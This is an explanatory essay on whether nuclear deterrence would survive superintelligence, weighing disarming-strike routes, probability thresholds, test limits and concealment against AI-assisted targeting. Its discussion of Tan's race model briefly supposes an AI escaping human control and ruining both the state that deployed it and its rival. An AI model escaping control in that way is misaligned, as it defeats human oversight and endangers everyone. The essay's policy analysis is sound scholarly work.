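# Arguments that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence

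## Second-strike forces and the claim that superintelligence could disarm them

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attack, or from some other unwelcome act, by threatening a nuclear response whose harm would outweigh anything the adversary could gain. The threat depends on second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two states both have that ability, each can destroy the other's cities no matter which strikes first. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction (MAD), and it has held between Washington and Moscow since the 1960s.

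Some writers on artificial intelligence think nuclear deterrence may end because a state with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could find, disable or intercept every weapon its rival would retaliate with, and could then dictate terms. The forecasters, policy analysts and scholars who disagree argue that nuclear-armed states would stay vulnerable to each other, or that AI would make it easier to secure the ability to retaliate. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, leaves deterrence intact, the state that builds it first will not rule the world. If AGI breaks deterrence, they expect states to run great risks to restore it, and they see grave danger whichever state builds AGI first.

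### The weapons that have to survive

An attacker considering a first strike has to weigh the retaliation that would follow, and the size of the victim's arsenal matters only insofar as it affects that retaliation. A thousand warheads at a few known airfields could all be destroyed in the first half-hour. In a crisis, that vulnerability would give the enemy an incentive to strike and the owner an incentive to use the warheads early. A hundred warheads on submarines that nobody can find would create neither incentive.

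In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the three largest arsenals in January 2026 as follows.

| Warheads | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
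| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

Deployed warheads are mounted on missiles or kept at bases with operational forces, and retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled. The American and Russian figures have been harder to check since February 2026, when the New START treaty expired and the official declarations it required stopped.

All three states spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher. Submarines are the hardest to find because they can stay submerged for months, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and searchers have to pick out faint machinery noise in a loud ocean. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. China's six submarines carry far fewer, with twelve single-warhead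 missiles each, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

Russia and China also carry intercontinental missiles on trucks. The trucks hide in tunnels or under netting and move in short bursts, at night or under cloud cover. The United States has no such missiles because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear weapons being driven past their towns.

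Missile silos are visible to commercial satellites, so they rely on hardened construction and numbers to survive an attack. China has built three new silo fields, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into them. An attacker who could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to hit them all. A country can also avoid losing its silo missiles by launching on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack, before the first warhead lands.

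Bombers survive by taking off or by scattering to other airfields. The United States has 65 nuclear-capable bombers, Russia about 60 and China 20. Russia had a few more until 2025, when Ukrainian drones struck several on the ground. Satellite images from that year show Russia dispersing much of its fleet to other bases.

These weapons are useless without an order to fire. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems detect attacks and pass on launch orders. The United States has more than 150 of them, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches, ground radars, airborne command posts and radio links to forces in the field. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. States have also prepared for the loss of their entire command system. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may instruct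 the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

China needs a closer look than the other two because most of these writers have in mind an AI race between it and the United States. The Bulletin's table lists 475 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, of which about 130 are mobile and the rest are silos. Yet Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), whose article *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* contains the table, think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, and they can account for a stockpile above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. A country that stores its warheads separately relies on having time to bring them out, but China appears to be reducing that reliance. The Pentagon reports near-continuous submarine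 patrols and early-warning satellites that can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and it expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. An argument that works for Russia's arsenal may therefore work less well for China's today, but better in five years.

### Three routes to disarming a rival

Winter-Levy gave his interview together with Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer and former White House official who co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay with him on AI and mutual assured destruction. Lalwani distinguished three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike.

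Superintelligence could be used to carry out a disarming strike, an attack that aims to destroy the victim's nuclear weapons and leave it unable to retaliate. A fully successful one is known as a "splendid first strike". It is the extreme case of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The attacker would need to locate every submarine, truck, loaded silo and bomber, and hit them all at nearly the same time. AI might help most with locating them. Satellites, intercepts and sonar already produce more data than human analysts can read, and software that narrowed the area where a launcher might be would also reduce the number of warheads needed to cover it.

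An attacker could instead disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks, so that the weapons survive but no order reaches them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack on these networks the most plausible way for AI to matter, and also the hardest to assess, because outsiders know so little about the networks or their flaws. The effect would probably not last. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, observes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that a state can repair its communications. He concludes that the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or toppling the government.

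The remaining option is to shoot down the rival's missiles after launch. A defence has less than half an hour to detect the launch, track warheads travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single missile, but that their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage.

The routes are more dangerous in combination, so showing that no single route suffices does not show that second-strike forces would survive. Winter-Levy grants that a cyberattack that only delayed the rival's response could buy time to hunt its submarines and trucks. By the same reasoning, interceptors that could not stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

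### The claim that superintelligence opens these routes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the claim to a wide audience in his essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024). Goldstein and Salib summarise him as arguing that superintelligent systems would use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. They add that, if he is right, the first nuclear power to build AGI would soon be the only nuclear power, and could use the threat of annihilation to demand tribute or annex territory.

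*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a broader case. The paper is better known for proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It distinguishes two grades of "superweapon". One, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure or a new generation of drones, would give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning it could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. The other would give a state a "strategic monopoly", upending the nuclear balance and leaving rivals at its mercy. AI forecasters usually call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one actor could impose its will on all others.

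Their candidates for the higher grade follow Lalwani's routes fairly closely. A "transparent ocean" would reveal submarines, AI might pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile shield could stop whatever the rival managed to fire. They also imagine AI-generated deception on a scale that prevents a state from seeing what its enemy is doing, which is the candidate closest to an attack on NC3. Finally, they allow for weapons that nobody can yet foresee.

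The passage is short and carefully conditional. It gives no probability or date for any of these weapons, and no engineering argument that one could be built. It relies on the general premise that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, which makes it hard to refute. Showing that sonar will never make the ocean transparent, for example, would not rule out the unforeseen weapons. A full answer has to find limits that would apply to any technology, or non-technical reasons to think that a leader would hold back or a rival would keep up.

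People's positions depend partly on their training. Aschenbrenner comes from an AI laboratory and from forecasting. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, ran Google and the data company Scale AI, respectively. On the other side, Winter-Levy and Lalwani work on AI policy, as does Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein is a philosopher who has worked on AI safety. Salib and Goldstein are unsure whether AGI would break deterrence, while Fearon is fairly confident that it would not. Fearon comes from the academic study of war and relies on the work of Edward Geist, a nuclear scholar at the RAND Corporation. Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines whether AI could make a splendid first strike possible and concludes that it probably could not. Each camp's weakest assumptions tend to be about the other's field. Winter-Levy complains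 that the two communities hardly talk, and that AI experts know what is coming but not how deterrence works, while nuclear experts understand deterrence but not what is coming.

### A wrestling match and an auction

Fearon's explanation of why it would matter so much if one state could disarm another begins with a point from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Nuclear weapons were revolutionary less because of their power than because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a struggle between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the side with more size, strength and skill could win even if it cared less about the prize. A struggle between nuclear powers resembles an auction, in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear escalation or by being willing to suffer limited nuclear damage. A side that is losing on the battlefield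 can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares counts at least as much as how strong it is.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 per cent of the United States', and a tiny economy compared with either. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 60 warheads. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been helpless against a determined major power unless it was allied with another. With nuclear weapons, it can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States' thousands of extra warheads have given it no noticeable power to make Kim Jong Un stop building more. Fearon applies this to AGI, arguing that even enormous economic growth would not let a state march into the capital of a nuclear-armed adversary.

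The example illustrates the logic but is weak evidence for it. North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the five decades before that. It had China as an ally, and Seoul lies within easy reach of its conventional weapons, as Fearon notes. His argument also requires that the weaker state's forces can survive an attack, since a disarmed state has nothing to bid, and Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks doubt that they can.

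Nuclear deterrence does not protect everything a state values. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They expect that if the United States lost the AGI race but kept its arsenal, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe, and the winner might fight proxy wars with impunity. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by subnuclear dominance. The two sides' disagreement is therefore narrower than their rhetoric suggests, and is about whether nuclear weapons would still deter invasion and annihilation.

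### What "survives" can mean

The claim that deterrence would survive superintelligence may mean that retaliation would remain certain, so any attacker would know in advance that it would lose cities. This is the classical picture of mutual assured destruction (MAD). It is also the most demanding version of the thesis, because it requires a large force that stays out of reach whatever the attacker invents.

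A more modest version holds only that retaliation would remain possible. The attacker might have a fair chance of destroying every weapon but could not rule out that one submarine or a few missile trucks would survive. Fearon mostly defends this version. He doubts that AGI could give a leader "high confidence" in a disarming strike, and thinks few leaders would risk one without it.

Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much the mere possibility of retaliation deters. Theorists of MAD, who predominate in universities, hold that destroying nine-tenths of an enemy's weapons gains almost nothing. Destroying nine-tenths of China's arsenal would leave about 62 warheads, roughly what North Korea has in total. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, the policy of reducing the harm done by retaliation even where it cannot be prevented, because they consider losing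 two cities very different from losing twenty. In Fearon's auction, a state that expects to lose two cities can bid higher than one that expects to lose twenty, so if AI gave a state a partial ability to disarm a rival, that ability might yield political leverage in a crisis even if nobody used it.

Deterrence may also recover after a period of weakness. One side's new capability may outpace the other's countermeasures for a while, creating what strategists call a window of vulnerability, until the threatened state closes it by hiding, dispersing or adding to its forces. Winter-Levy sees a mild precedent in the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and Moscow was slow to adapt. Even so, the US advantage never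 came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

Lalwani argues that with AI, the outcome depends on how fast progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state responds. A fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months, would favour the attacker, and he accepts that it "could really change the calculus". Even if deterrence recovered after three years, a nuclear war could break out in the second. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could also decide to attack first because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a disarming capability.

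## The argument that no attacker could be sure of destroying every weapon

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for weapons that nobody can yet foresee, so examining today's sensors and missiles one by one will not answer their argument. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. He points out that if writers may credit AI with any power the laws of physics permit, they can meet every countermeasure with a new invention, and the only sensible policy left is to destroy all AI research immediately. One limit he suggests is a shortage of information. No AI, however clever, could predict next week's winning lottery numbers, because the facts that determine the draw are out of its reach. Fearon thinks the outcome of a disarming strike is hard to forecast for a similar reason. AI might well improve an attacker's chances, but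 it could not give a leader an estimate of them that he should trust.

### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

Fearon notes that an attacker would have to hit submarines, missile trucks and bombers at nearly the same moment, and also destroy buried stores of weapons that crews could load onto any of them. Sensors have to find each target, software has to combine their readings, a missile has to fly as designed, and people have to do whatever the machines do not. Automating these human tasks removes human error but adds more hardware and software that can fail. Fearon puts the number of uncertain steps in the thousands.

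Complexity alone would not make a plan to destroy every weapon hopeless. A national air traffic system also depends on a vast number of parts working together, and passengers trust it because it runs every day and its operators learn from its failures. Fearon contrasts it with a "one off" operation, which is specific to one enemy on one day and which nobody can test beforehand.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the answer to the question in the title of their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, is probably no, in large part because an attacker could not rehearse its strike. This applies to cyberattacks as much as missiles. Winter-Levy explained that an attacker could not test its malware on the rival's real command networks, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to build a virtual or physical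 copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the best-protected systems in the world. Fearon adds that the attacker's own networks may contain an intruder. A general who cannot rule that out has reason to doubt any complicated plan, and Fearon thinks this could be a mild force for peace.

Because a disarming strike cannot be tested, an attacker would have to rely on simulations. Better AI would probably improve them, but there are no real disarming strikes to compare them with, so it would be very hard to tell whether a more elaborate forecast was more accurate or more misleading. Fearon says he cannot see how AGI could reliably estimate the probability of success. He says Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine all the sensor readings into a complete picture of the enemy's forces, because too much information is missing and there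 are too many possibilities. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The argument that a strike cannot be tested does not depend on Geist's claim, because it allows that the strike might work.

Lalwani argues that before launching, an attacker would have to be certain it had found every weapon, which means being certain it had seen through every attempt at concealment. Even if every entry on its target list were accurate, the list could omit a store of warheads that nobody suspected. Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it. If he did, he would still have to risk the country on that belief by launching an attack, which Winter-Levy expects would involve hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons.

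### How sure an attacker would have to be

How much the missing probability matters depends on how high it would need to be. Suppose a strike has probability *p* of destroying everything the rival could retaliate with. Success brings the attacker a gain *V*. Failure brings retaliation, which costs *D*. The attack also has a cost *I* whether or not it works, which includes fallout and the reaction of allies and voters as well as the price of the missiles. If leaving the rival alone is worth zero, striking pays only when

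*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* > 0.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*V* + *D*) > *D* + *I*, and therefore

*p* > (*D* + *I*) / (*V* + *D*).

If we ignore *I*, and retaliation would be exactly as bad as victory would be good, the attacker needs a better than even chance of success. If retaliation would be nine times as bad, the attacker needs more than a 90 per cent chance, and at ninety-nine times, more than 99 per cent. Most people would say the harm of losing several large cities far outweighs any benefit from dominating a rival, so an ordinary leader in peacetime would need to be close to certain of success.

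The consequences of attacking can alone be enough to rule out a strike. Once *I* is as large as *V*, the threshold reaches 100 per cent and no level of reliability is enough. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, suggests that some of these consequences are becoming less severe. He writes that strategists once expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that such an attack would kill tens of thousands.

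*V* is uncertain too. Winter-Levy observes that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban but failed to impose its political preferences either time. Writers who expect AI to bring abundance argue that greater wealth would change both *V* and *D*.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan states the same condition as the prize at which a first strike breaks even, *V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. He uses it to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to build AGI. In the standoff, a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war raises the prize needed to justify starting one. In the race, he argues, waiting does not protect a state, because an AI that escaped control would ruin it along with the state that deployed the AI. The expected loss from such a catastrophe is therefore the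 same whether a state deploys or waits, so a worse catastrophe would not deter it from deploying.

Tan's conclusion also depends on the assumption that AGI would give the winner of the race total dominance and leave the loser almost nothing. Fearon disputes this. In Tan's equations, the prize needed to set off a rush to deploy is *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), where *S* is the loser's share of the benefits, π is the chance that the AI is safe and *I* is now the cost of building it. Raising *S* from zero to 0.4 makes the required prize five times as large. If surviving nuclear forces protected the loser's share, both sides would have less reason to hurry.

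The assumption that waiting is worth zero can also fail in the nuclear case, because a leader who thinks the rival is about to attack does not regard waiting as safe. If waiting carries an expected loss *W*, the threshold falls to (*D* + *I* − *W*)/(*V* + *D*). If retaliation is 99 times as bad as victory is good and *I* is negligible, a *W* half the size of *D* lowers the required probability from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. Fearon considers a premeditated attack unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis or the opening days of a war, when each side may fear that the other will strike first.

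Fear of losing the AI race might itself make *W* large, though Winter-Levy thinks a failed strike would weigh more heavily on most leaders. They know what nuclear war looks like, while a world where a rival has won the race is much harder to picture and may not be so bad. This is plausible for leaders who share his doubts about AI dominance, but less reassuring about those who believe Aschenbrenner.

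### Three hundred targets

An attack on many targets can be far less likely to succeed than an attack on any one of them. Suppose an attacker must destroy 300 targets, a modest number given that China alone has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles. If the attacker has the same chance of destroying each target, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance of destroying them all is the single-target chance raised to the power of 300.

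| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 300 | Average number of survivors | Chance that five or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 1 in 5 million | 15 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 5% | 3 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 97% | 0.03 | almost 100% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would leave at least one intact nineteen times out of twenty. At 99.9 per cent per target, the chance of destroying them all is 74 per cent. Under the decision rule, that would be enough only for a leader who thought retaliation less than three times as bad as victory was good. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every target, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 30,000 per target.

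An attacker could improve its odds by aiming several weapons at each target. If one weapon has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, two have a 99 per cent chance and three a 99.9 per cent chance, provided that they fail independently. But weapons aimed at the same target would often fail for the same reason. For example, a missile truck that has moved will survive every weapon aimed at its old position.

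The 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300 targets assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that every failure has a single common cause, such as a flaw in the software that distinguishes launchers from decoys. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance against each target would then have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 300 and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. A failed strike would leave the attacker facing the rival's entire arsenal, whereas an average of three missiles would survive if failures were independent.

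A mixture of shared and separate failures is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the strike cannot fully succeed because the rival has discovered the plan or has a kind of weapon the attacker doesn't know about. Otherwise, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target. The overall chance of complete success is then 67 per cent. Perfecting every missile and sensor would raise it only to 90 per cent.

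A leader who needs 99 per cent therefore has to know that the chance of any such shared fault is below one in a hundred. The lack of a rehearsal matters most here, because test launches and trials of individual sensors reveal the faults of each component but can miss a fault that appears only when the whole plan is used against the real enemy. It also limits Pimpale's argument that the obstacles to a disarming strike have been cost and not physics. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware much cheaper, which would let an attacker buy more missiles and sensors for each target but would not let it rehearse the whole strike.

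No country has fully rehearsed either a disarming strike or retaliation, but the defender needs only a few of its weapons to work. If each of 300 launchers had a 1 per cent chance of surviving and firing, and these chances were independent, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. A single failure could still stop them all, most obviously in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because launchers that depend on the same order will not fire if it never arrives. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to an attack on command networks. The sealed letters on British submarines and the Soviet Perimeter system guard against such a failure.

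### Whether a good record could replace a rehearsal

Fearon treats the operation as a whole, which nobody can test. But an attacker could test much of it in pieces. A state could have an AI predict where a particular missile truck will be tomorrow and check the prediction against a satellite photograph. Whenever the US Navy trailed a Soviet submarine during the Cold War, it was in effect rehearsing one of the hardest parts of a disarming strike. A superintelligent system might accumulate a very large number of such checked predictions. It might also have a record of being right about engineering and military questions on which human experts were wrong. A president who knew that record could reasonably trust the system on a question that nobody could test.

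The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories now vouch for the arsenal with computer models and smaller experiments. Those models draw on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, whereas a simulation of a disarming strike would have no earlier strikes to draw on. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) similarly argues that an early-warning algorithm for recognising a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated attacks, which increases the risk of a flaw. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) names two technical barriers to trusting AI with nuclear decisions: a shortage of training data and a lack of adversarial robustness, the ability to keep performing well when somebody is trying to fool the system.

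Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a procedure fails less than once in a hundred attempts takes about 300 consecutive trials without a failure. No state could stage even one full disarming strike as a trial. For individual targets, meeting the standard of one failure in 30,000 would take about 90,000 trials without a failure. A system that made thousands of checkable predictions a day might complete them within a couple of months.

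Those trials might not show how well the system would work in a crisis. The record would come from peacetime, and in a crisis the rival could disable satellites, send its trucks to places it had never used before and bring out decoys it had held in reserve. Worse, the record would leave out some of the system's errors, because a launcher that no sensor ever detects never counts as a miss, and a decoy that also fools the satellite photograph counts as a success.

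A president could have every reason to trust a system's forecasts and still be unsure that an attack would succeed. Forecasters call a system well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 90 per cent chance happen nine times out of ten. Such a system would lower its estimate to allow for what it could not observe, and might put the odds of success at 60 per cent. If the rival had hidden its forces carefully, an estimate of 60 per cent seems more likely than one of 99. Against a small or careless nuclear power, the system might have good grounds for near-certainty. Fearon applies his argument to states with well-postured forces, so it gives little reason to expect that such a power could still deter an attack.

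Leaders can also be confident without good grounds. Horowitz describes "hype periods", usually early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than people believe. During a hype period, users are prone to automation bias, meaning they stop looking for the machine's mistakes. Horowitz is writing about AI built for specific tasks, not AGI, but the pattern could apply to both. A leader in a trust gap would pass up a strike that would have worked, so deterrence would hold, but a leader in a hype period might order a strike that was going to fail.

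Horowitz's example of healthy distrust is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when an early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position, working with a more impressive system, would defer to it. Leaders have good reason to doubt a promise of success that cannot be tested, but they or their advisers may not feel that doubt.

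### How much retaliation is enough to deter

The decision rule and the 300-target calculation both count anything short of complete success as failure, which may be too strict. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would almost always miss something, but would have a 92 per cent chance of leaving five launchers or fewer. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, told them that an attack by five weapons seemed to her extremely different from an attack by 300. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts a strike as successful if it destroys "almost all" of the rival's weapons and the attacker does not suffer "unacceptable damage" in return.

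Pimpale argues that missile defence could intercept missiles fired by any launchers that survived a first strike, so the better the defence, the less thorough the strike would have to be. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and the defence stopped nine out of ten, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would have a 74 per cent chance of suffering no retaliation at all, up from 5 per cent without the defence. But a single American or Russian submarine can carry many more warheads than a truck, so "five or fewer survivors" could mean five warheads or several hundred. The defence would also be facing its first real barrage, so the problem of testing applies to it too.

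According to Winter-Levy, MAD theorists think that pursuing a partial disarming capability is pointless, and also dangerous because it threatens the forces on which the other side's security depends. Supporters of damage limitation argue that such a capability might save cities in a war. They also argue that it may help to deter a rival before war begins, because American threats to escalate become more credible if the rival believes that the United States could limit the damage to itself.

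Much of the dispute is about the shape of *D*. If harm rises in proportion to the number of warheads that land, every weapon destroyed in advance reduces it, but if the first few warheads do nearly all the harm that a leader cares about, destroying nine-tenths of the enemy's force achieves little. Damage limitation better describes the physical harm, since ten times as many people live in twenty cities as in two of the same size. But MAD better describes the politics of an unprovoked attack, since it is hard to imagine a government choosing a war, losing two of its largest cities in an afternoon and considering the result a success.

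Luisa Rodriguez writes in her summary of the interview that even a first-strike capability that was 95 per cent effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. This could mean a 95 per cent chance of destroying every weapon and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none, or a strike that was certain to destroy 95 per cent of the weapons, which would leave 15 out of 300. A MAD theorist would reject both. A supporter of damage limitation would find the certain but partial strike useless as a way to start a war, but might value it highly once a war seemed unavoidable.

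A few surviving warheads are probably enough to prevent an attack when neither side expects war, but they are a much less dependable deterrent when both do. Suppose a leader expects to lose three cities if he strikes first and twenty if his rival does. In a calm year, when he expects no attack, striking would mean losing three cities in exchange for *V*, and a sane leader would not do it. In a crisis, leaving aside *V* and *I*, striking first reduces his expected losses once he puts the chance of being attacked above 15 per cent. If he shares the MAD school's view that losing three cities is about as bad as losing twenty, he has no reason to strike until he is nearly certain that an attack is coming.

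American policy offers evidence for both schools. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is talking about spending around 3.5 trillion dollars over twenty years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Its willingness to consider such a sum shows that it takes a small arsenal seriously, as MAD theorists would expect. It also believes that protection against a limited attack is worth buying even if it remains vulnerable to a large one, which is the damage-limitation view. Winter-Levy concludes that no technical fact can settle what counts as unacceptable damage, because that depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology.

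### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy cites this as evidence that states do not always use the power they have. He says American leaders did not want another war, did not want the world to see them as the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike. If the United States held back for these reasons when its rival had no nuclear weapons, a state that had found a way to disarm a nuclear-armed rival might hold back too.

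The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so *D* was comparatively small. As *D* approaches zero, the threshold becomes *I*/*V*, the cost of attacking divided by the gain. On Winter-Levy's reading, American leaders held back because *I* was high, for moral and political reasons. They may equally have held back because they thought *p* was low. Until 1948 the United States had at most a few dozen bombs, and it would have had to carry them deep into a very large country in propeller-driven aircraft. *D* was also above zero, because American planners expected that the Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe. A government that doubted it could win, and expected to lose its allies in the attempt, had reason not to attack even without strong moral objections.

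American leaders also believed that they had more time than they did. The Central Intelligence Agency thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, so no year seemed like the last chance to act. A government that expected its lead in AI to last only months might feel much more pressure. American restraint after 1945 also came in peacetime. The monopoly had begun with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, during a war against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

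The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect. A state with a mature disarming capability would be far better placed to win than the United States was in 1948, so a low *p* might no longer hold it back. But its target would be an established nuclear power, and a mistake would do much more harm than anything President Truman had to fear. The monopoly is also a single case, involving one democracy for four years. It shows that a government can hold a great military advantage over a hostile rival and let the rival catch up, but not how often governments would do so.

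## The argument that AI helps the defender to hide, move and retaliate

An attacker who needs a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers has to keep that chance up while their owner works to bring it down. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of Geist's book, Herbert Lin of Stanford University calls it absurd to expect the owner to do nothing. Lin also thinks the owner has an advantage because it knows the weaknesses of its own submarines and trucks better than any enemy does. It can therefore simulate attacks on them, try out a countermeasure and see whether the attack still works. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. According to Lin, Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding.

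If Geist is right, AI could make mutual vulnerability more secure than it is today, which goes further than Fearon's claim that a disarming strike would be too uncertain to risk. Lin points to encouraging precedents. When missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, states put several warheads on each missile and added decoys. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew low, jammed the radar and scattered chaff, which produces false echoes. But the Cold War powers that led this contest had roughly equal technology. A state far behind in AI could respond only with countermeasures that do not depend on AI, so it matters which countermeasures depend on it.

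### Measures that need little or no AI

Some of the cheapest measures protect missile trucks. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could hang netting over its roads and build dummy launchers that look and behave like real ones. Netting hides where a truck stops or turns off, and a fine metal mesh also blocks radar, so deterrence might depend on whether AI can detect trucks under the netting.

Dummy launchers use up the attacker's warheads. If China built ten convincing dummies for each of its 130 or so mobile launchers and spread them out, an attacker who could not tell them apart would have to hit 1,430 vehicles instead of 130. The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads, and aiming two at each of China's 345 or so silos would leave about 1,080 for the vehicles. The United States would have to bring more warheads out of storage or sort the launchers from the dummies. If its software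 mistook one launcher in a hundred for a dummy, with independent errors, there would be a 73 per cent chance that at least one of the 130 would not be targeted.

The dummies become more expensive as sensors improve. One that fools a camera might still be detectable because its engine is cold, its tracks are too shallow or no maintenance crew ever visits it. Good dummies also create a political problem, because they will fool treaty inspectors as well as attackers. A rival that counts launchers from satellite photographs could mistake a thousand dummies for a huge build-up and build more missiles in response.

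Random movement addresses a different danger, that software might learn a unit's habits and predict where its trucks will go. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that no AI could foresee a general's choice if he made it by tossing coins in private. A commander could choose hiding places the same way. If each truck could be in any of 20 shelters, an attacker who had not seen it arrive would have to hit all 20 to be sure of hitting it. The Carter administration planned a similar system in 1979, with 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, but President Reagan dropped the plan two years later. Random choices do not protect a truck that a satellite has followed to its shelter, so they work best when combined with netting or cloud.

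Winter-Levy adds that states could make their launchers drive faster. If a truck leaves a known position half an hour before the warheads arrive and drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 2,830 square kilometres, so the attacker has more than twice the area to bombard. The gain is smaller if the truck has to stay on roads. Winter-Levy warns that driving nuclear missiles faster also makes accidents more likely.

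Sending trucks out of their bases during a crisis makes the weapons safer, but it may also convince the other side that it has little time left to act. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that a country preparing to attack can look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears an attack. States can reduce this risk by dispersing their forces routinely, but that leads to more wear, more accidents and more opportunities for theft.

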